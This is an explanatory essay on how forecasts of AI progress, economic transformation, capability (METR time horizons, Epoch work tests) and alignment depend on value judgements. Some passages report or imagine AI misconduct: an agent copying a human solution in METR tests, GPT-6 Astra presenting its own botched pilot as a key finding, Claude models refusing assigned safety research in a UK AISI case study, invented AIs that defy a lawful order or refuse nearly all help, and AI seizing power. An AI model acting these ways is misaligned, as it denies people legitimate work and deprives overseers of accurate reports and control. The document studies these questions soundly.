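An average also depends on who answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". His objection is to the choice of topic and doesn't show that anyone who answered gave the wrong number. But if many unworried researchers declined for the same reason, their absence would affect the average.

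AI Impacts has some evidence that this effect was small. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Respondents who had given little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as the whole group. But when AI Impacts asked people who declined the 2024 survey why, two of the twelve who answered said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

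### Do more specific questions give different answers?

Each respondent also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One asked for the probability that AI advances will cause this, and another for the probability that they will within the next 100 years. The third asked about one possible cause, human inability to control advanced AI.

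| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run impact of HLMI | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

If many respondents had counted many outcomes besides extinction and disempowerment as extremely bad, the answers in the top row should be well above the others. Respondents did have other bad futures in mind, since 73% of those asked said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. Yet the median for "extremely bad" was no higher than the medians for the specific questions. Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined involved extinction or similar disempowerment.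 This is fairly good evidence that differences in what respondents count as extremely bad don't greatly affect the typical answer.

The means agree less well. The mean for "extremely bad" is lower than the other three, whereas a broad reading of "extremely bad" would make it higher. Some respondents may think humanity could permanently lose power without the result being extremely bad. The question format could also explain the difference, because people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes may well give the worst one less than they would if asked about it alone.

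Some of the differences can't come from values. Inability to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so those outcomes can't be more likely from that cause than from all causes together. But the group asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, while the group asked about AI advances in general gave 5%. If mentioning a cause can add five points to the median, we couldn't detect a value judgement that moved it by two or three points in these results.

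The specific questions also require a value judgement, because respondents have to decide what kind of disempowerment is "similarly" severe to extinction. AI Impacts didn't ask about extinction alone, which would have made a cleaner comparison. Grace concedes in the FAQ that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and says that some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments.

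Comparing each person's two answers would be a better test than comparing medians. Someone who gives 20% to "extremely bad" outcomes and 2% to extinction or disempowerment is probably counting other futures as extremely bad. Someone who gives the reverse may think that disempowerment wouldn't be so terrible. If there were equal numbers of both, the medians could match even though the two groups disagreed. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers and that Tom Adamczewski has released open-source code for analysing them, so anyone could make this comparison.

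## Transformative AI and economic growth

Some forecasters judge AI by how much it changes the world, rather than by how it compares with a person, and call it transformative if the change is large enough. The term comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that was deciding how much to spend on risks from AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution.

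Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, chose this comparison openly on grounds of importance. He wanted to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply, so he started from the most significant developments in history. He admitted that the definition left "a great deal of room for judgment" and added a more detailed one, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that people come to credit as the main driver of such a transition.
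- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It takes the form of surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI-centred technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The second route counts jobs or wages, so it depends on the same kind of weights as OpenAI's definition of AGI. Unlike that definition, it fixes the base year. The first and third routes require someone to decide what is comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

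### Comparable in what respect?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to reduce the ambiguity by distinguishing three levels. AI is "narrowly transformative" if it could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. It is "transformative" if it could irreversibly change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. It is "radically transformative" if the effects are also extreme enough to shift measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Only this level corresponds to Karnofsky's definition.

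All three levels require practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems, since societies have made much progress against such biases and can make more. But a woman whom biased hiring systems reject throughout her working life doesn't get those years back. Whether bias counts as reversible depends on whether we are considering societies or individuals.

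The top level also depends on which measures we use. An earlier definition by Allan Dafoe, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote, refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which are three different things. The table roughly ranks the two revolutions and nuclear weapons by four standards. Historians could dispute some of the placements, but no two standards give the same ranking.

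| Standard | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (points added to annual growth) | industrial revolution | agricultural revolution | nuclear weapons |
| Living standards (improvement) | industrial revolution | nuclear weapons | agricultural revolution |
| Power to destroy | nuclear weapons | industrial revolution | agricultural revolution |
| Ways of life | agricultural revolution | industrial revolution | nuclear weapons |

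Measured by output, the industrial revolution was a far bigger change than the start of farming. According to the historical estimates in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), growth in gross world product (the combined GDP of all countries) first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, thousands of years after farming began, and passed 3% shortly after 1900.

Agriculture comes last on living standards because early farmers may well have been worse off than the hunter-gatherers before them, and more of them lived under rigid hierarchies or in slavery. Nuclear weapons come second because they had little direct effect on living standards. But it is hard to think of a bigger change in how people spend their days and whom they live among than the one from foraging to settled civilisation.

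Even the industrial revolution looks different under different standards. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* charts six long-run measures: life expectancy, GDP per head, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and the share of people living in a democracy. All six changed far more after industrialisation than in any earlier period of recorded history. Global life expectancy, for example, rose by about 36 years, after varying by perhaps five years in the whole pre-industrial era.

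Muehlhauser acknowledges that the underlying list of what makes up well-being is controversial. It includes happiness and social ties, but nobody has measured either for long enough to chart them. He uses war-making capacity as a proxy for technology in general, reasoning that a society able to bomb the other side of the world can also send goods there. A pacifist might accept the correlation and still refuse to call the result a measure of well-being.

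The choice of measure also affects the date given to the transformation. World GDP per head had clearly started to rise by 1850. But *The Hinge of Human History* (2023) recounts that John Stuart Mill doubted machines had lightened anyone's daily toil, and that in 1871 he still thought they had not begun to bring about the "great changes in human destiny" he expected. His doubts had some basis, since rising material living standards in early industrial England did not always bring workers better health or shorter hours, according to LSE (2022). A forecaster who judged AI by Mill's standard could reasonably give a date decades later than one who judged it by output, even if both expected the same events.

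### Ten times faster

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a number instead of the historical comparison. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described transformative AI as making economic growth ten times faster. She reasoned that growth in gross world product rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. The world economy now grows at 2–3% a year, so a similar acceleration would take it to 20–30%.

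Under Cotra's definition, the AI must be able to produce this growth if people use it everywhere that it would be profitable. Davidson studied a slightly different quantity, "explosive growth", which means that gross world product actually grows by more than 30% in a year. Statisticians could report whether explosive growth had happened. But if laws or caution kept people from using the technology, somebody would have to estimate how fast the economy would otherwise have grown to tell whether the AI met Cotra's threshold.

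*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates three things that forecasters tend to conflate: what AI can do, how widely people use it, and how much society changes as a result. Cotra's threshold is mostly about what AI can do, while Davidson's can't be met without widespread use.

A factor of ten is also only one way to measure the historical change in growth. Going from 0.1% to 1% multiplied growth by ten, but it added just 0.9 percentage points. If AI had to add the same number of points today, growth would only need to reach about 4%. The ratio does fit the long-run pattern better. In Davidson's data, growth rose tenfold from 0.03% to 0.3% by the year 1400, and tenfold again to 3% after 1900, so the next step in the series would be 30%. Using the ratio is still a choice, and it raises the bar from about 4% growth, which would make for a good decade, to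 30%, which would double the economy in under three years.

### What forecasters expect

Most economists expect growth far below 20%. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked about US rather than world GDP, but the forecasts are so far below the thresholds that this difference matters little.

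The International Monetary Fund forecast world economic growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Times of Oman's *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026).

| Forecast or threshold | Growth per year | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' median, US, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| IMF, world, 2026 | 3.1% | 23 years |
| Economists' median, US, 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 20 years |
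| AI experts' median, US, 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid | 5.3% | 13 years |
| Cotra's transformative AI, world | 20–30% | 2.6 to 3.8 years |
| Davidson's explosive growth, world | over 30% | under 2.6 years |

In the "rapid" progress scenario, AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and do them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average. Such systems would probably qualify as transformative under Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages, which is one of Open Philanthropy's definitions. But the median economist expected them to add only about one percentage point to growth, which falls far short of another of its definitions.

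The disagreement about AI's effect on economic growth is mainly factual. Karger and colleagues found that experts differ more over what highly capable AI would do to the economy than over how soon it will arrive. Respondents who expected little acceleration cited slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks and an ageing population. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% in total to US GDP over ten years, with people who think growth above 30% a year is plausible.

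We can't infer from the survey how likely AI experts think explosive growth is. When Karger and colleagues pooled the forecasts into a single distribution, they capped growth at 10% to keep a few extreme answers from dominating, and the AI experts' distribution reached that cap.

### Two goods and three growth rates

All these forecasts assume we know what it means for an economy to grow by 30%. This is simple if the economy produces only wheat, but if it produces many things whose quantities change at different rates, somebody has to decide how to add them up. AI is likely to make that decision matter more than usual.

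A hypothetical economy produces only software and care, starting with 100 units of each at a price of 1 per unit. Then AI lowers the price of software to 0.1, so people buy 1,000 units of it, while the quantity and price of care stay the same.

| | Quantity before | Price before | Quantity after | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Care | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

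People spend 200 in total both before and after, so simply adding up the money would show no growth at all. To measure the change in quantities, statisticians hold prices fixed. Let $p^0$ and $q^0$ be the old prices and quantities, and $p^1$ and $q^1$ the new ones. Growth at old prices is

$$Q_{\text{old}} = \frac{\sum p^0 q^1}{\sum p^0 q^0} = \frac{1000 + 100}{100 + 100} = 5.5,$$

and growth at new prices is

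$$Q_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum p^1 q^1}{\sum p^1 q^0} = \frac{100 + 100}{10 + 100} \approx 1.8.$$

The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, $\sqrt{5.5 \times 1.818} \approx 3.2$. If the change took five years, the three methods give very different annual rates.

| Method | Output multiplied by | Growth per year | At least 20%? | Over 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 5.5 | 41% | yes | yes |
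| Fisher index | 3.2 | 26% | yes | no |
| New prices | 1.8 | 13% | no | no |

So the same five years contain explosive growth, growth in Cotra's range or neither, depending on the formula.

Which prices to use is mostly a matter of convention. Old prices exaggerate the gain because they value the thousandth unit of software as highly as each of the first hundred, even though people bought it only because it was cheap. New prices understate the gain. The Fisher index is a sensible compromise, and US statisticians use a version of it for GDP. Someone who thinks care matters more than software has no special reason to object to the formula, so long as the question writer names it in advance. A world total also depends on the exchange rates used to combine countries, and the question writer can name those in advance too.

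### Prices as a measure of worth

All three methods weight goods by their market prices. That is harder to defend as a convention if growth is meant to measure how much better off people are.

GDP mostly leaves out unpaid work, which causes the same problem here as in OpenAI's definition of AGI. Suppose the people in this economy also provide 100 units of unpaid care for their own children and parents, both before and after the change. If we include this care and value it at the price of paid care, the Fisher index is 2.4 instead of 3.2, and annual growth is 19% instead of 26%. The same software then no longer brings the economy to Cotra's threshold.

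Free goods also distort measured growth. If AI had made software free rather than cheap, and people still used 1,000 units, growth at new prices would be zero and the Fisher index would be about 2.3. Annual growth would again be 19%, so the economy would appear to grow more slowly than if the software were cheap. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) expects advanced AI to widen the gap between price and benefit, because a digital good can bring immense benefits at a price close to zero. Ruan adds that AI systems may get better at satisfying wants they helped to create, in which case even a high price is weak evidence that people are better off.

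Distribution doesn't affect the index. The growth rate is 26% whether everyone shares the extra 900 units of software or a single company buys them. The index also doesn't subtract harms. If half of the new software were tools for fraud and the other half tools for detecting it, statisticians would count both, as long as people paid for them.

We could correct for this by counting care at home, giving extra weight to what poor people receive and subtracting fraud. The result might be a better measure of what matters, but people would have to agree on the price of an hour with one's own child and on how much more a dollar means to a poor family. A forecast of the corrected figure would depend on those judgements.

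### Forecasting production for its own sake

The best defence of growth thresholds is that people can agree that growth has reached one without agreeing that the growth is good, so GDP doesn't have to measure what matters. National accountants designed GDP to measure production, mainly production for sale, and they publish the rules. An environmentalist who fears 30% growth and an investor who wants it can look up the same figure. A question writer still has to name the agency and the date of the release, because statisticians revise their estimates.

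Growth also has a long record that forecasters can study. Davidson could weigh 150 years of steady growth in the richest economies against 10,000 years of accelerating growth worldwide, and use economic models to examine whether AI might bring the acceleration back. In those models, more ideas once led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. AI workers could take the place of the extra people. Forecasters have no comparable record for "human flourishing" or for transitions of historic significance.

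This defence works for a forecast that is only about production. If the question is whether gross world product will grow by more than 30% in some year before 2100, values enter through the choice of topic and the choice of measure, which other people made long ago. But hardly anyone is interested in explosive growth only as a fact about production. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat GDP as a suitable long-term measure of human progress "for obvious reasons". Open Philanthropy wanted growth forecasts because they seemed relevant to when the world would change as profoundly as it did in the industrial revolution. Anyone who uses a growth rate to answer that question needs some reason to think that production tracks what they care about.

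### Transformation without growth

Davidson reasons that strong evidence for about 3% growth until 2100 would rule out explosive growth, and therefore transformative AI, this century. The inference from no explosive growth to no transformative AI depends on defining transformative AI by growth. Karnofsky's third route to transformative AI was through surveillance and weapons, neither of which requires explosive growth.

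A government could use AI to read every message and identify every organiser before a protest began. Its citizens might never again be able to remove that government, even if the economy kept growing at 3%. A definition of transformative AI based on a growth threshold would exclude this case. Whether it is as significant as the industrial revolution depends on how much political freedom matters compared with income. Karnofsky left this open, saying it would depend on the details. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use AI surveillance as an example of *narrowly* transformative AI, though they concede that lasting authoritarian rule could have much wider effects.

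People could also lose influence over the world without any sign of it in GDP. The economist Anton Korinek began his review of Davidson's work by asking "growth in what?" *Comments on GWP Growth* points out that GDP covers goods that humans consume and investment in producing them. Most of what an AI system uses, such as electricity and server maintenance, counts only as an input.

Korinek imagines two trading islands, one of humans and one of AIs. The humans sell oil and buy astonishing services, but those services are a small part of what they consume, and oil keeps getting more expensive. Human GDP rises modestly while the AI economy nearly doubles every year. Korinek considers something like this a central scenario and says human living standards might even fall. Someone who thinks only human consumption matters could say that little had happened, while someone who cares about who controls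 the future would probably call it the largest change in history.

In the most extreme case, AI kills everyone before it affects the economy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Yudkowsky and a sceptical economist could give the same growth forecast for every year before human extinction.

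Growth figures can also come too late to act on. In a comment on *My attempt to think about AI timelines*, one forecaster argues that the point of no return matters more than whether AI transforms the economy within a few years of its invention. Open Philanthropy, explaining its definition of transformative AI, similarly suggests that the effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, although most of them came later. In Muehlhauser's figures, world GDP per head was still within its ancient range in 1800, so a forecaster waiting for growth to accelerate would have seen very little until it was too late to do much about it.

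## Task length as a measure of capability: METR's time horizon

A forecaster who doesn't want to wait for the economy to change can test AI systems directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them, expresses a model's results on a large set of tasks as a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where a task's length is how long skilled people take to do it. (A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.)

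The time horizon is a strong candidate for a neutral measure of capability. People who disagree about whether to halt AI research or speed it up could run the same tasks and get the same number, without first agreeing on what intelligence is or what an hour of childcare is worth.

### How METR calculates it

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, has four steps:

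1. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check.
2. It times people on them. The testers are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so testers who need one hour and four hours make it a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
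3. It runs the AI six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

If people take time $t$ over a task, the model's chance of completing it is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since the exponent is zero when $t = h$ and the formula then gives 1/2. A larger $\beta$ makes the chance of success fall faster as tasks get longer.

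*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports METR's time horizon estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, as about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. Putting $t = 20$ and $P = 0.8$ into the formula gives $\beta \approx 0.95$, and we can then calculate the rest of the curve.

| Time the task takes people | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96% |
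| 20 minutes | 80% |
| 55 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 26% |
| 4 hours | 12% |

GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a "common currency" for very different tasks. The time-horizon formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though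 both are tenfold increases. This matters to anyone who extrapolates the trend, but the problem is statistical and doesn't involve values.

### From two hours to a working week

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, at about 110 minutes. The longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. If the trend held for real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long tasks within five years.

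The horizon has recently grown faster than a doubling every seven months. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a report in The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Astra came out less than 17 months after o3. Doubling every seven months would have taken the horizon from o3's 110 minutes to less than ten hours in that time, compared with about 40 hours in a working week.

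To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, which lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, but even this set had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. For Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February, the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's David Rein insisted that the description of the estimate as "extremely noisy" was meant literally.

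The results also became more sensitive to the analysis because there were so few hard tasks. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, so METR can again estimate a time horizon for the best models.

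### What METR has to choose

METR could have made several choices differently, and most of the alternatives would multiply or divide the horizon by some factor $k$. If the horizon doubles every $D$ months, dividing it by $k$ means that models reach any given length $D \log_2 k$ months later. So we can compare the choices by how many months they move a forecast.

The table assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months. The figures for reliability come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. The figures for human testers come from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data that found the doubling time much more robust than the horizons. The last row uses a calculation from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares horizons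 extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's figures for its own research work.

| Alternative choice | Effect on the horizon | Effect on the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Require 80% success instead of 50% | divides it by 2.75 | 5 months later |
| Require 99% success instead of 50% | divides it by about 29 | 17 months later |
| Use testers who are consistently faster or slower, by the typical spread between people | divides or multiplies it by 2.3 | 4 months later or earlier |
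| Take people's failed attempts into account | raises it by 28–47% | 1 to 2 months earlier |
| Use OpenAI's research work instead of METR's tasks, at 80% success | divides it by 33 | 18 months later |

The last delay is probably too short, because Naam also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's own work is growing more slowly.

The choice of how to average human completion times and how to treat failed attempts is a matter of convention. Statisticians can debate it without discussing what they want from AI.

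The choice of tasks, testers and reliability depends largely on what somebody wants to use the number for. METR picked tasks that would indicate how much AI could help with AI research, and a hospital manager would pick others. Its testers come to each task without background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. A company considering replacing an experienced employee would need different times. Someone who plans to check every result may accept 50% reliability, but hardly anyone would accept it from a machine that fills prescriptions.

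How bad a mistake would be is a value judgement, but people don't have to agree on it to use METR's results. METR can read both the 50% and the 80% horizon off the same curve, so readers can use the one that suits their tolerance for mistakes. Value judgements are a problem mainly when someone presents a horizon on software tasks as a measure of AI's ability to do human work in general, which METR warns against.

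Defining success is the choice most likely to involve a value judgement. The definition seldom matters when a program scores the task, though even then METR has to decide what counts as cheating. In one of its studies, an AI agent sometimes found the human programmer's solution online, and METR excluded those runs. An employer might have welcomed the quick answer, but METR wanted to test whether the agent could write the code itself.

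### Code that passes the tests

Useful software has to do more than pass tests. The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to accept, and they have to look after the code afterwards.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two standards. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own programmers between 20 minutes and four hours. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found that none could be accepted without changes. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 more minutes of work on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

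Four is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing submissions were good enough, all four would still fall short one time in 16. METR's own staff also reviewed the submissions, and they may have been stricter or more lenient than the maintainers.

METR (2026) later addressed both worries by having four maintainers of three projects review 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) by five AI models and 47 by people, without knowing which came from AI. The projects had already accepted all 47 human patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them in the study. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the AI models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the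 AI patches that passed the tests.

This doesn't show that AI can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their code after getting comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so today's models may well do better.

Changing the standard of success could still have a large effect on a time horizon. If maintainers accepted 70% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code that passes the tests, whatever the length of the task, the model's 50% horizon would drop from 55 minutes to 28. If they accepted only half, the model would have no 50% horizon, because it would need to pass the tests every time to reach 50%.

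The right standard depends on who will use the code. METR points out that large, mature projects need very high standards of documentation and testing, and that much other software doesn't. A start-up that plans to throw its prototype away next month could reasonably accept a patch that these maintainers would reject. METR also says documentation and tidy code might matter less if AI maintains the code, though it thinks this somewhat unlikely.

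### Marking AI like an employee

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work. Anson Ho had earlier tried something similar with his own job, and called the method "subjective" in an article for Epoch AI. The October 2026 round tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used a list of what they would expect from an employee who did the same task.

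Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these expectations on average. They still count a score of 65% as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. The remaining 35% may also be the hardest part. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments somebody could run.

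The next round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A model can therefore rank high on the index without doing work that is good enough for Epoch.

Some of the mistakes would count as mistakes by anyone's standard. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the models being tested too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Other faults depend more on taste. Fable 5.1 drew a graph crammed with information, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. Epoch preferred the simple chart, but a specialist journal might have wanted the detail.

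METR had the same difficulty when it added open-ended tasks to its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, which here must mean useful to METR.

Measures that come closer to useful work generally depend more on someone's standard of good work. A program can check whether code gives the right output, but maintainers have to decide whether they want to look after it for years, and Epoch has to decide whether an article is worth publishing.

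The set of tasks also changes as AI improves. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch now uses AI for part of that work. Dropping tasks that AI has mastered lowers the average score. If 11 tasks average 65%, keeping a twelfth with full marks would raise the average to 68%.

### Can professionals agree on good work?

An evaluative standard can still be reliable. Editors, engineers and surgeons routinely judge their colleagues' work, and if they mostly agree, a forecaster can predict their verdicts without sharing their values. Judges may find it harder to agree about an AI's conduct, but code seems a promising case.

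The maintainers' verdicts on human patches give some idea of how reliable their judgements are. A maintainer had originally accepted each of the 47 patches, yet the reviewers would have rejected about 15 of them. That is a lot of disagreement among people who work on the same projects, though some of it may have arisen because the reviewers couldn't run the usual automatic checks or because a project's standards had changed over the years.

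Without knowing which patches were AI-written, the reviewers still accepted 68% of the human ones and only between a third and a half of the AI ones that had passed the tests, so their verdicts weren't random. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. The reviewers seem to have agreed fairly well about how good a patch was, but less well about whether it was good enough to accept.

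A question writer could ask when the maintainers of ten named projects will accept AI patches as often as human ones in a blind review. Each verdict would involve a value judgement, but people with opposed views about AI could count the verdicts and get the same answer. With many reviewers, the result would depend less on any one person's taste than it does when a platform appoints a single judge. Comparing AI and human patches from the same period would also help if maintainers became stricter or more lenient overall, but not if they stopped caring about something that people do better than AI, such as writing readable code. METR expects that standards may shift as AI agents write and review more code.

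Agreement within a profession also doesn't show that its standard is good. The designers of a social media app might all consider a feature excellent because it keeps teenagers scrolling past midnight. A parent could accept a forecast of when AI will match those designers as accurate, but still object to a headline that called the AI's output "useful work".

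## What counts as an aligned system

An aligned system is roughly one that acts as it should, so a forecast about alignment depends on a value judgement that a measure of capability can avoid. When researchers say that alignment will be hard, or that the first superhuman AI will probably be misaligned, their prediction depends on what they mean by "should".

### Intentions, values and catastrophe

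Paul Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is intent aligned if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". The definition concerns the AI's motives rather than its skill. Under this definition, an assistant who buys you apples because they mistakenly believe you like them is still aligned with you. Working out what is morally right is a separate problem.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six possible goals for alignment, of which this is only one. The table applies them to an invented case in which a lonely man who drinks too much tells his AI to "get me something to cheer me up".

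| The AI aligns with | What it might do |
|---|---|
| his instructions | buy anything that will cheer him up |
| his expressed intentions | buy whisky, because that is what he means |
| his revealed preferences | buy whisky, because he does so every Friday |
| his informed preferences | buy what he would choose if he were rational and knew the state of his liver |
| his interests | help him see a friend or a doctor |
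| values | do what it morally ought to do, which may also depend on his children |

Gabriel favours the last of these. He says maximally aligned AI would do what it ought to do, "judged from an appropriate evaluative standpoint". He thinks engineers need principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, and that they don't have to find the true moral theory first.

Other definitions require much less. Gabriel calls a conception of alignment minimalist if it means tying AI to some plausible set of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes. AI companies often concentrate on the worst of those outcomes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assesses the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that substantially contribute to later catastrophic outcomes". This defines a risk rather than alignment, but it could easily lead people to call a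 system aligned as long as it doesn't cause a catastrophe or seize power.

### A servant, an objector and an idler

Three invented systems show how far apart these definitions are.

- The servant runs a dictator's police files. It finds the people he wants found, never deceives him and has no plans of its own.
- The objector works for a city's housing office. A court has lawfully ordered the eviction of a family in January, but the objector refuses to send the notice because it thinks the eviction is wrong. It does the rest of its work well.
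- The idler answers questions from the public. Almost any answer could conceivably hurt somebody, so it tells nearly everyone to consult a professional.

| | Tries to do what its operator wants | Acts on appropriate values | Doesn't cause a catastrophe or seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | aligned | misaligned | aligned, unless helping a tyrant counts |
| Objector | misaligned | aligned, if it is right about the eviction | aligned |
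| Idler | misaligned | misaligned, if it ought to help | aligned |

Some of these entries are debatable. Gabriel says an individual or a society could define the values an AI acts on, so the servant passes his test if that individual is the dictator, though his demand for fair principles is meant to rule this out. Whether the servant passes the last test depends partly on whether a lasting tyranny is a catastrophe. If the idler were useless only because it wasn't clever enough to help, it would be trying to do what people wanted, so Christiano would have to call it aligned.

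In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in the research. These results could reassure someone who is worried only about sabotage, but they would not reassure someone who wants models to pursue the goals they are given.

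To see what this does to a forecast, suppose that everyone agrees on the following probabilities for the first AI that is far more capable than people:

| What the AI is like | Probability |
|---|---|
| Does what its operator wants, and the operator uses it decently | 45% |
| Does what its operator wants, and the operator is a tyrant | 15% |
| Helps, but refuses orders that really are wrong | 10% |
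| Harmless and useless | 10% |
| Seizes power against everyone's wishes | 20% |

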